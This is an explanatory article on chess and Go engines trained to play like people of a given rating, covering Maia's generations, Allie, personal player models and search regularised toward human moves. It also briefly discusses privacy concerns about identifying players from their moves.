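# Human-like game engines and whether playing at a person's level makes AI a better partner

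## What is a human-like game engine, and why not simply weaken a strong one?

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess or Go. Most builders want their engine to find the strongest move, and in both games engines have surpassed the best human players. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. Today's superhuman engines, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero in chess and KataGo in Go, are much stronger. Builders of a human-like engine instead train it to play the move that a person of a stated strength would play in the same position, mistakes included.

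Human-like engines appeal partly as better sparring partners, since losing every game to a superhuman engine is neither fun nor instructive. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives a more general motive, arguing that in many fields people will keep working alongside AI after it has overtaken them, and that a program whose approach differs greatly from a person's may be hard to learn from or even dangerous to follow. The paper studies the problem in chess because chess has superhuman engines, an enormous record of human decisions and an accurate measure of each player's skill. Whether an engine that moves like a person is easier to work with is a separate empirical question.

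### Policy, value and search

Modern engines combine a policy, a value and a search, and one chess position is enough to explain all three. The position comes from Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), which announced the human-like chess engine Maia. White has a big advantage and a pawn on b5, which can advance to b6, attacking the black queen, or capture on a6. Advancing is tempting but wrong, because the queen captures on c5 and White loses most of the advantage. Capturing on a6 forces open that side of the board and should win the game.

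A policy is a rule or model that gives each legal move a probability. For example, in this position a policy might give the advance 0.5, the capture 0.3, and the other moves a total of 0.2. The value of a position is the expected result of the game from there. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the value for White might be 0.9 now and 0.6 after the advance and the queen's reply. The value depends on who will play the remaining moves and how. Stockfish's developers derive their win probabilities from games between equal copies of the engine, and note that a player may win against a weak opponent even from a position with a negative evaluation.

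Search means looking ahead through continuations before choosing a move. The traditional form in chess is minimax. The engine tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth. It then evaluates the final positions and picks the move that leaves it best off against the best reply. Programmers count depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. Two plies are enough to expose the pawn advance. At greater depths, engines cannot examine every branch, so they discard most of them early.

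AlphaGo's successors use Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on the policy to decide where to look. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described the version in AlphaGo Zero. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the program stores the policy's probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions that lay beyond the move. Each simulated line of play follows the move with the largest

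Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The term U favours moves that have a high probability and few visits. It shrinks as a move's visits increase, and the choice then depends on Q. In the example, the early simulations would go mostly to the pawn advance. As they reached the queen's capture, the average value of the advance would fall, and later simulations would shift to the capture on a6. At the end the program chooses according to the visit counts, so it can still play the right move when the policy favours the wrong one.

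### Self-play and learning from human games

The policy and the value need training, and there are two main sources of data. One is self-play. The program starts with a randomly initialised neural network and plays against itself, using search for every move. The trainers then adjust the network so that its policy **p** comes closer to the probabilities **π** that the search produced, and its value *v* comes closer to the actual result *z*. In symbols, they minimise

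l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²,

where the first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied this method to chess with a program called AlphaZero. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the finished program won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72, although some people disputed the match conditions. Leela Chess Zero, usually just Leela, is an open-source implementation of the same design.

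The other source is a record of what people did. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict what the person did in each recorded situation, which in chess or Go means giving a high probability to the move they played. The game's result is used in training only if the model also learns to estimate the value of a position.

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, with a network of the same architecture trained on expert games from the KGS Go server. The second network predicted the moves of human professionals more accurately, yet the self-play program was beating it within a day of training. Silver and colleagues concluded that self-play may have led to a strategy different in kind from human play. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented the absence of human data as an advantage because human knowledge no longer limited the program,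 but a human-like engine has to reproduce those limits.

### Ratings, ranks and the cost of a move

Chess players measure strength with ratings. In the Elo system, if players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Only the difference matters, so a rating means nothing without a pool of opponents to anchor it.

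*PAWN* (2026), a study of the value of chess pieces, puts the first version of Stockfish at about 2,747 and Stockfish 18 at 3,692. By the same formula, the older program should score less than half a point in a hundred games against the newer one. Search added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, raising it from 3,055, when it simply played the move its policy ranked highest, to 5,185. Even without search, it was about as strong as the AlphaGo version that defeated the European Go champion.

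Much of the research on human-like chess uses games from Lichess, a free website. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that the site uses a newer formula called Glicko-2 and starts every player at 1500, while the international federation, FIDE, uses Elo for over-the-board play. A person's Lichess rating is often higher than their FIDE rating, and there is no exact conversion. "A 1500 player" in a Lichess study is therefore roughly the site's average user, and probably weaker than a tournament player would expect. Go players traditionally use ranks instead. Kyu ranks count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, amateur dan ranks then count up from 1, and professionals have a separate dan scale. Between amateurs, a one-rank difference is roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places at the start.

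Ratings describe results over many games. For a single move, researchers use centipawn loss, which is how far the move falls short of the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move keeps White three pawns ahead and the move played leaves White half a pawn ahead, the loss is 250 centipawns. The same loss matters far less when White was already ten pawns ahead. For this reason, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg convert evaluations into chances of winning and call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance by at least 10 percentage points. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same threshold.

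### What goes wrong when a strong engine plays badly on purpose

Chess sites offered weaker opponents by handicapping a strong engine long before anyone trained an engine on human games for this purpose. The most common method is to limit search depth, and another is to add random errors. Stockfish has 21 skill levels, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) lists approximate ratings of 1,320 for level 0, 2,204 for level 5 and at least 3,200 for level 20. A related option accepts a target rating. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engine at reduced strength evaluates several candidate moves at shallow depth and then applies a random bias that can favour a weaker one.

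People who play against such engines often find them strange. The author of *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a self-described weak player, complains that an engine weakened to that level played very unnaturally. The book gives a position in which the engine's bishop has one obvious retreat, to b3. Even a poor human player would move it there, but a program that picks at random among moves within some number of centipawns of the best may leave it where it is. A programmer can partly fix this by comparing the best move with the second best to catch glaring blunders, or by forbidding every move that gives up material, but the author found that such rules produce unnatural play in other positions.

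A centipawn figure measures how bad a mistake is, but not how tempting it is. In the position with the pawn on b5, advancing to b6 loses most of White's large advantage, and a person plays it because it attacks the queen. Another move might lose just as much and occur to nobody, but a random bias treats the two alike. The opponent then faces a run of strong moves, several of them beyond a player of the advertised level, followed by an absurd blunder.

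The settings also don't always produce their nominal strength. Flick and colleagues played Stockfish 15.1 against itself at nominal ratings of 1350 (the lowest that version allows), 2000 and 2500, with 10 milliseconds per move. The 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest one. The 2500 setting comfortably beat the 2000 setting but scored only 93.9% against the lowest, which corresponds to a gap of about 474 points instead of the nominal 1,150. All 18 of its losses to the lowest setting were long games ending in checkmate. Flick and colleagues could not establish the cause, though they suggest that random move selection may do more damage the longer a game lasts. Hardware and thinking time also affect these numbers, so the result is weak evidence of how the same settings would behave on another machine. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a weakened engine's nominal rating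 as a human rating.

### Does a weaker engine predict weaker players?

Players' sense that an engine feels wrong is hard to compare across engines, so researchers usually measure move-matching accuracy instead. This is the share of positions from real games in which the model's most probable move, or an ordinary engine's chosen move, matches the one the person played. A perfect score is impossible because players of the same rating choose different moves, and one person may choose differently when they see the same position again.

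McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used this measure in 2020 to test whether handicapping an engine makes it more human. They sorted Lichess games into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and took 10,000 games from each. They excluded the fastest games, moves by players with under 30 seconds on the clock, and the first ten plies of every game, which players often play from memory. This left about 500,000 positions per group. They gave these positions to 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, and to eight versions of Leela, saved at different stages of its training and ranging from weak to very strong.

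Limiting Stockfish's search depth made it weaker but did not make it play more like weaker players. If it had, a shallow version would have predicted the 1100 group best and a deeper one the 1900 group. Instead, every version, matching between 33% and 41% of human moves, did better on stronger players than on weaker ones. The deepest version matched the 1900 group about 5 percentage points more often than the 1100 group, yet it was also the best Stockfish for predicting weak players, despite being far stronger than they are. Accuracy did not even fall steadily as depth was reduced, since depth 1 beat depth 5. Leela reached 46% at its best, but its accuracy barely changed with the players' ratings. One mid-strength version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each engine predicted players at different levels roughly equally well, so none captured how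 people play at a particular level.

This test covered depth limits and early stages of training, but not the random-error settings. Those would hardly do better, because a random mistake matches a person's mistake only by luck. Maia Chess similarly describes depth-limited Stockfish as ordinary Stockfish play with a lot of noise mixed in. The b5 position is a small piece of evidence that human errors are not just noise. Versions of Maia trained on players rated 1100 to 1400 predict the tempting advance, which the player in the actual game chose, while versions trained on players rated 1500 and above predict the capture. If weak players made good moves interrupted by random blunders, no model could capture how people play at a given level, and a strong engine with the right error rate would be about as human as an engine could get.

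### Equal strength, the same moves, and a good partner

"Playing at a human level" can mean that an engine wins as often as a person of some rating, or that it chooses the moves such a person would choose. The depth-limited versions of Stockfish show that an engine can match a person's strength without playing the same moves. An engine trained to imitate people's moves can also end up stronger than they are. *ChessArena* (2025), a testbed for language models that play chess, reports that the Maia version trained on players rated around 1100 has a rating of about 1600 on a live platform. This is probably because the most common move among many weak players is often better than the move any one of them makes, since choosing the most common move filters out individual mistakes.

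Being a good partner is a separate quality, measured by what happens to the person: whether a team with the engine wins more, whether its advice helps, whether a student improves. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 recent lines of chess research and treated playing strength, human-likeness and the benefit of combining people with AI as different things to measure. Only seven of the 84 evaluated that benefit. They distinguish augmentation, where a person does better with the engine than alone, from synergy, which also requires the pair to do better than the engine alone. A club player who consults Stockfish during a game will easily achieve augmentation but usually not synergy, because departing from Stockfish's choice is more likely to spoil a good move than to improve it.

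An engine's rating and move-matching score are not enough to determine which engine would help a person most. An engine could have exactly the same rating as its partner and still leave them in positions they cannot handle. It could also predict every move its partner would make but teach them nothing, because it repeats their mistakes. A superhuman engine might be an excellent partner if it were skill-compatible, meaning that its moves leave a weaker teammate in positions they can manage.

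## How is a model trained to move like a player of a given strength?

Human-like engines learn mainly by behavioural cloning. The trainers split recorded games into single decisions, each made up of a position *s*, the player's rating *r* and the move *m* that the player chose. The network receives the position and returns a policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average of

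L = −log p(m | s, r).

In the earlier position with the white pawn on b5, if the network gives the tempting advance to b6 a probability of 0.5 and the player advances, the loss for that decision is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the network gives the advance only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The advance throws away most of White's advantage, but that doesn't affect the loss. Over many games, the loss is smallest when the probabilities match how often players actually choose each move. If 60% of players at some level advance the pawn, the best probability for that move is 0.6. In this way a network can learn which mistakes tempt players at each level.

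The designer still has to decide how to give the model the rating and how to represent the board. Three generations of Maia, developed largely at the University of Toronto, differ in how they do this.

### Maia: nine separate networks

For the first Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network for each of nine rating groups, from the 1100s to the 1900s, instead of giving a network the rating as input. Each network learned only from games in which both players belonged to its group. The networks had the same general design as Leela's, and each trained on 12 million games, enough for Leela to progress from random moves to superhuman play. As in AlphaZero, each network has a policy output and a value output. In Maia, the policy predicts the next human move, and the value estimates the player's chance of winning a game between people.

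Maia plays without search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, move-matching accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further simulations made no difference. In the b5 position, for example, search would rule out the advance that weaker players find tempting. Other researchers have since found forms of search that slightly improve the predictions. Giving the networks the 12 plies that led up to the position raised accuracy by about 3 points.

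The networks matched between 46% and 53% of human moves. The lowest figure, for the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, equalled the highest for any version of Leela on any group. More importantly, each network was most accurate near its own level and got steadily worse further away. No version of Stockfish or Leela showed this pattern. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8%, on players in the 1200s, and the 1900 network at 52.9%, on players in the 1900s. Several networks did best slightly above their own level, perhaps because stronger players are more consistent and so slightly easier to predict.

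Any two of the nine networks chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, more often than any of them agreed with Stockfish or Leela. So Maia mostly learned how people play in general, and the rating changed a minority of the moves.

### Maia-2: one network with ratings as input

Even if nine independent networks are each accurate, their predictions can vary across ratings in ways that real players' moves would not. Suppose that 40% of players rated 1300 find the right move in some position, as do 43% at 1400 and 46% at 1500. Because each network has its own errors, the three predictions might be 44%, 39% and 48%, which wrongly implies that players find the move less often at 1400 than at 1300. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) call such predictions incoherent. They argue that an incoherent model is a poor basis for a teaching tool because a student needs a realistic path from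 one level to the next.

The test for this problem was whether the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating. A single dip anywhere on the scale counted as a failure. The original Maia passed in about 1% of a large set of positions.

Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with one and uses skill conditioning, which means that the ratings are part of the input. The network first turns the position into a stack of feature maps, each an 8×8 grid of numbers that records where on the board some learned pattern occurs. It then combines the maps through attention, the central mechanism of the transformer networks behind today's language models. For each map the network computes a query, a key and a value (a list of numbers here, unrelated to the value of a position). The better one map's query matches another map's key, the more of the other map's value enters the result. In symbols,

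attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax converts the matches into weights that add up to 1. Tang and colleagues insert the ratings into the queries:

Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*.

Here e_a and e_o are embeddings, learned lists of numbers that represent the ratings of the active player and the opponent. The symbol ⊕ joins the two lists end to end, and W* is a learned matrix. The same position therefore produces different weights for a 1200 player and a 1900 player, so the network can emphasise different features of the board at each level. Maia-2 has 11 rating embeddings, one for each 100-point band from 1100 to 2000, one for players below 1100 and one for players above 2000. Jiao and colleagues have since used this setting to study what the network represents when it imitates weak players.

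Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million Lichess games, containing 9.1 billion positions. They over-sampled games between players of different strengths, which the original Maia had left out. They also trained the network to predict facts about each move, such as which piece moves and whether it gives check, so that it would learn more from each example. Unlike the original Maia, Maia-2 receives only the current position, which reduced the computation needed for training and lets the model handle puzzles, where no earlier moves exist.

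Coherence improved a great deal. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, up from 1%. Tang and colleagues chose not to force this figure higher, because real behaviour may change irregularly from one level to the next. Changing the active player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6%. This difference seems plausible, since people sometimes take more risks against a weaker opponent but mostly play the move they think is best.

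Averaged over three skill groups, Maia-2 matched 53.3% of moves and the best single Maia network 51.4%. That gain of almost 2 points overstates the practical improvement, because people would use different Maia networks for different levels. With the best Maia network for each group, the average is 52.4%, and Maia-2's lead shrinks to less than a point. Maia-2 has a clearer advantage in perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the moves people actually played. A model that always gave the played move a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Maia-2 scored 4.07, and the best Maia network 4.67.

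Tang and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on Lichess. Players who challenged their bots played either Maia or Maia-2. They asked for a rematch 40.3% of the time against Maia and 41.2% of the time against Maia-2. The difference is too small to show that people found Maia-2 more human, but its coherence did not make it less appealing to play.

### Maia-3: a network built around the board

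*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new transformer architecture, also called Chessformer, and uses it to train Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026), a study of human-like search, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. A transformer processes its input as a set of tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. In Chessformer, the tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Maia-2 instead applies attention to feature maps that each cover the whole board, and Allie, a rival human-like engine, represents a game as a sequence of moves.

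Each square's token starts with 12 entries, one for each type of piece in each colour, which show what stands on the square. Another 12 entries for each of the seven previous positions bring the total to 96. Two rating embeddings of 128 numbers each, one for each player, bring it to 352. The trainers also turn the board so that the network always receives it from the viewpoint of the player to move.

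Attention alone contains no information about the positions of tokens, so designers of transformers have to add it. In text, the distance between two words is a reasonable guide to how closely they are related, but distance works badly in chess. A bishop on a1 can cross an open diagonal to h8, the opposite corner, in one move, but it can never reach b1, the square beside it. The relevant connections also change during the game. A long diagonal matters less when pawns block it, and a knight's jump from a square matters only if a knight stands there.

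Chessformer deals with this through what Monroe and colleagues call geometric attention bias. For squares *i* and *j*, the attention score becomes

A_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + B_ij,

where the first term is the usual match between a query and a key, and B_ij is a bias that depends on the whole position. In the largest model, each layer computes the bias in three steps:

1. It reduces each square's token to 32 numbers and compresses the resulting 2,048 numbers into a summary of the board with 128.
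2. From the summary, it computes 128 mixing weights for each attention head. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side.
3. It uses the weights to mix 128 learned templates, each a 64×64 table with an entry for every pair of squares, and adds the mixture to that head's attention scores.

Monroe and colleagues illustrate the result with a white rook on c1. The query-key match gives high scores to the important pieces on the board, and the bias gives high scores to squares a rook's move away. Added together, the two scores pick out a pinned black knight on c5. The bias also varies with the position. In one head of a related network, it covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end.

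To test how much the geometric bias contributes, they trained versions with about 5 million parameters that encode location in simpler ways. Those reached 54.6% and 54.7% accuracy, compared with 55.4% with the bias. A version with the bias and only 3 million parameters reached 54.8%. The bias therefore adds somewhat less than a percentage point of accuracy, or allows similar accuracy with about a third fewer parameters.

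The output follows the geometry of the board as well. Earlier models chose from a long list of possible moves, in which nothing indicated that two moves shared a starting square. Chessformer computes one list of numbers for each square as a starting point, another for each square as a destination, and scores every pair:

score(i → j) = f_i · t_j / √d.

This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores. In the example, advancing the pawn is the pair b5–b6 and the capture is b5–a6. Castling counts as a two-square king move. Only promotion needs extra scores, because a pawn reaching the last rank can become any of four pieces. Softmax then turns the scores into a policy.

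Maia-3 plays like a human because of the data it learns from; nothing in this design is specific to human-like play. Monroe and colleagues also trained a Chessformer on games that Leela had played against itself. With that network, the full Leela engine was more than 100 Elo points stronger than with an older network of similar size.

### Giving every rating its due

Maia-3 drops the rating bands. It computes the embedding for a rating *k* by mixing two learned embeddings, an approach that Monroe and colleagues took from Allie:

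e_k = g · e_weak + (1 − g) · e_strong, with g = (5000 − k) / 5000.

The weak embedding corresponds to a rating of 0 and the strong one to 5000, far beyond any human player. For a player rated 1500, g = 3500/5000 = 0.7, so the embedding is 70% weak and 30% strong. At 1600 the proportions are 68% and 32%, and at 2500 they are equal. The formula gives every rating its own embedding, and similar ratings get similar ones. Play need not change evenly with rating, because the rest of the network can respond nonlinearly to the mixture. Maia-2, by contrast, cannot distinguish a player rated 1510 from one rated 1590, or a player rated 2050 from a grandmaster.

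A model needs training games from every rating it is meant to imitate. Monroe and colleagues used Lichess blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game, from January 2023 to July 2025. Most of these games come from the middle of the rating range. A network trained on all of them would mostly learn to predict average players, since errors on rare ratings would barely affect the total loss.

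Monroe and colleagues therefore resampled the games, sorting them into 22 bins by the two players' average rating. Twenty bins each covered 100 points between 600 and 2600, and the other two covered ratings below and above that range. From each chunk of 20,000 games, they kept at most ten per bin. This leaves no more than 220 games, or about 1% of the chunk, which is practical only because Lichess has so many games. Rare bins may still get fewer than ten games from a chunk, so the balance is approximate at the extremes.

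The released engine, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, lets users set the two players' ratings separately. Its temperature setting controls how it picks a move from its policy. At zero it always plays the most probable move, so a user who wants an opponent with realistic lapses needs a temperature above zero, which makes the engine sample from the policy.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. The set excludes opening moves and any moves made in time trouble.

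| Model | Parameters | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | No | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | No | 56.6% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | No | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
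| Maia, network nearest to the player's rating | 92 million in all | No | 51.6% |

The large Maia-3 is 5.1 points ahead of Maia-2, and the medium one is 4.6 points ahead with the same number of parameters as Maia-2. Some of this lead comes from move history. The small model matches 54.0% of moves when given only the current position and 55.4% when also given the seven previous positions. Using 31 previous positions doesn't improve the result. If history has a similar effect in larger models, it accounts for about 1.4 of the 5.1 points. Another 1.7 come from the increase in size from 5 million to 79 million parameters, and the remaining 2 come from everything else that changed, including the architecture, the choice of games and the resampling.

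The results for Maia-3 suggest that move history helps a model predict human moves, as did the 3-point gain from history in the original Maia. Tang and colleagues had left history out of Maia-2, partly because anecdotal evidence suggested it had little influence on people. History is almost irrelevant to finding the best move, which depends on the present position plus a few details such as castling rights. But people follow plans, and their recent moves show what they are trying to do and how well they understand the position. History helped most with low-rated players, whose moves vary more from person to person.

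Increasing the model's size, by contrast, helped most with strong players. Monroe and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two sources of error. Some error comes from randomness in the players' choices. If players of a certain rating split evenly between two moves, no model can predict more than half of their choices in that position. The rest comes from the model's limitations, and a better model can reduce it. Weak players' decisions are fairly simple but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50% however good the model is. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to capture. Maia-3's overall gain over Allie was small, but for very strong players it beat the best earlier model without search by up to 5 points.

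### Describing the player in words

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) replaces the rating with a written description of the opponent, including details such as the player's strength and preferred opening. Siu and Istead left the parameters of a strong Leela network unchanged and trained a second branch that takes the text as input and adds corrections to the network's internal calculations. The corrections start at zero, so the system plays exactly like Leela before training. It then learns from human games how each description should shift the moves.

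The method needed about 67 million positions, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2. On Allie's blitz benchmark it matched 55.5% of moves, slightly below Allie's 56.4%. However, the text input is less dependable than a number. Small changes in wording can noticeably change the policy, and asking for a player rated far below 600 partly brings back the original network's strong play, because the training games included nobody at that level. Siu and Istead tested the system only on recorded positions, so we don't yet know whether people would find that it plays like the person they described.

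### From a level to a person

Two players with the same rating can play very differently. One may attack at every opportunity while the other waits for mistakes. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, tried to capture such differences by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on a smaller and more specific set of data. They took the Maia network for players rated 1900 and trained a copy of it on the games of one player. It hardly mattered which of the nine networks they started from. The number of games mattered a great deal:

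| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 of a player's games made the predictions worse, probably because the network fitted chance patterns in the small sample. Fine-tuning on 20,000 or more improved them by 4 to 5 points. The gain continued long after the opening, when positions are almost always new, so the personal models had not simply memorised their players' favourite openings. They were also better at predicting serious mistakes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that a tutor could look for blunders to which the personal model assigns a much higher probability than the general model does. These mistakes are typical of the player but avoidable for others at the same level,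 so they should be good practice material. The researchers did not test this with learners.

The researchers also used the personal models to identify players. They took 100 games by one of 400 players, ran all 400 models on them, and guessed the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. They were right 98% of the time using all the moves, 95% without the first ten plies, and 55% without the first 30. Using only blunders, they were right 99% of the time, which suggests that players' mistakes are at least as distinctive as their good moves.

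A gap of a few points is enough for this because it adds up. Suppose that a model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of anybody else's. Over 3,000 moves, the right model should get about 1,650 correct and a wrong one about 1,500, while chance typically shifts each count by only 27 or so. The researchers also derived a formal guarantee. With *n* candidates, a base accuracy of at least one half and a relative advantage ε for the right model, it wins with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of moves exceeds

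(24 / ε²) · (ln n + ln(1/δ)).

With 400 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 19,900 moves. This bound is conservative, and 100 games contain far fewer moves.

Training a separate network for every candidate becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method for recognising speakers by their voices. Its network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and is trained to make the lists similar for games by the same player and different for games by different players. The average of a player's lists serves as a signature. To identify somebody, the program computes a signature from the unknown games and finds the closest one on file, without needing any training on that person's games.

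Given 100 games by an unknown player and 100 reference games from each of 2,844 candidates, the network identified the right player 98% of the time. A simple comparison of opening moves reached 93%, so openings alone were enough to identify most players. When the researchers removed the first 15 moves of each game, the simple method's accuracy fell to 24%, while the network's fell only to 86%. The network also did well among players with similar ratings, so it wasn't just estimating strength. Its accuracy dropped to 54% with 41,184 candidates, and to 31% for top players in a pool of 2,157. The network was trained on amateurs' games, and their habits may be a poor guide to what distinguishes one master from another.

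### Twenty games instead of five thousand

Recognizing a player from their moves takes about 100 games, but the fine-tuned models needed thousands. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. The paper's method, Maia4All, produces a personal model from about 20 games.

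Tang and colleagues start with Maia-2, which has one embedding for each rating band. In the first stage, they choose very active players from every band as prototypes, give each one an embedding, and train the whole network on their games, so that it learns to respond to differences between individuals as well as between levels. In the second stage, they freeze the network and train only an embedding for a new player. A separate program compares the new player's moves with those of the prototypes, and the new embedding starts as a weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings. Training on the player's available games then refines it. Twenty games can be enough to place someone among the players the network already covers, though they are far too few to retrain its 23 million parameters.

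With 800 positions, or about 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.2%. Fine-tuning Maia-2 directly, without the prototype stage, raised it to only 51.9%. With about 500 games, Maia4All reached 53.7%. The older method gained about 1.8 points with 5,000 games, so the comparison with that number is fair. But it gained 5 points with 40,000 games, so 20 games do not reveal everything that a long record can. The test also used active players whose histories Tang and colleagues had cut short. Someone who has played only 20 games may be less consistent and harder to model.

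Some of the gain may come from a more precise estimate of strength rather than from style. When Tang and colleagues plotted the starting embeddings, the players lined up roughly by rating, with individual variation around the line. Starting from the matched prototypes worked better than starting from the player's rating band (53.2% against 52.5% with 20 games), which suggests that the embeddings capture more than strength. *Matilda* separates strength from style by starting with a model that depends on rating and using a style vector for the player only to correct its prediction.

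A model of a person can also play games that the person never played. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) used a Chessformer to model eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, without using any of the games they had played against each other. Hanna then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same people. One method, which replaces the rating embedding with a personal one, mainly brought the proportions of wins, draws and losses closer to those in the real games. Another, which adjusts the probabilities of the five likeliest moves, mainly improved the match in openings. Under this second method, the correct assignment of models to players fitted the real openings best out of all 40,320 possible assignments. The models therefore reproduced something specific to each player, though only part of what happens when two particular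 people play each other.

### Consent and anonymity

These abilities raise concerns about privacy and impersonation. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as one that learns from one person's data and simulates what that person would do in new situations. Someone could pass such a model off as the real person, but many of the problems remain even when everybody knows it is a model. A player could practise against a model of an upcoming opponent, or use a superhuman engine to search it for weaknesses, without the opponent's knowledge or consent. Chess players already study their opponents' published games, and nobody has established that practising against a model works better, but it would take much less effort and could be unfair if only some players had access. Identifying players from their moves also threatens the anonymity of people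 who use a second account, perhaps to try out new ideas before a tournament. They can make identification harder by playing different openings on each account, but the network still identified most players with the openings removed.

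## How can play stay human-like at expert level, in chess and in Go?

The Maia networks play without search, which works well for imitating club players but badly for imitating experts. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced a rival engine, Allie. Playing without search and set to each opponent's level, Allie scored only 11.1% against human Lichess players rated above 2400, whereas a faithful imitation would have scored about 50%.

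### Why imitation falls short

One reason is that experts calculate. A strong player who sees a tempting capture will look a few moves ahead and reject it if they find a refutation. A policy network has to judge the same capture from the current position, without looking ahead. It can learn that strong players tend to avoid captures of this kind, but whether this one works may depend on a pawn on the other side of the board.

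The other reason is that one unsound move can undo many good ones. Suppose that an expert makes a losing mistake on 0.5% of moves and an imitation of the expert on 2%. Over a game of 40 moves, the expert has an 18% chance of making at least one losing mistake and the imitation a 55% chance. Yet the extra mistakes affect only 1.5% of moves, so they would barely lower the imitation's move-matching accuracy.

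The original Maia shows the same weakness. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that when the networks are trained on stronger players, they improve by much less than the players do. The 1900 network plays clearly below the level of the people it imitates, except in the very fastest games, where people also have to rely on intuition. In Go, programs trained only to imitate people had not got past a middling expert level on public servers, even when they learned from top players' games.

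### Search tied to a human policy

Ordinary search would repair the blunders, but it would also lead the engine away from human moves. Jacob and colleagues therefore search for good moves while charging a price for departing from what people do. Let h(a) be the probability that a human policy gives to move *a*, Q(a) the value that search finds for the move, and π(a) the probability that the engine will give it. The engine chooses π to maximise

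Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · D(π‖h), where D(π‖h) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / h(a)).

The first term is the expected result. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the engine favours moves that people seldom play. The constant λ sets the price. At the maximum, Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/h(a)) must be the same for every move, since otherwise shifting some probability from one move to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives

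π(a) = h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

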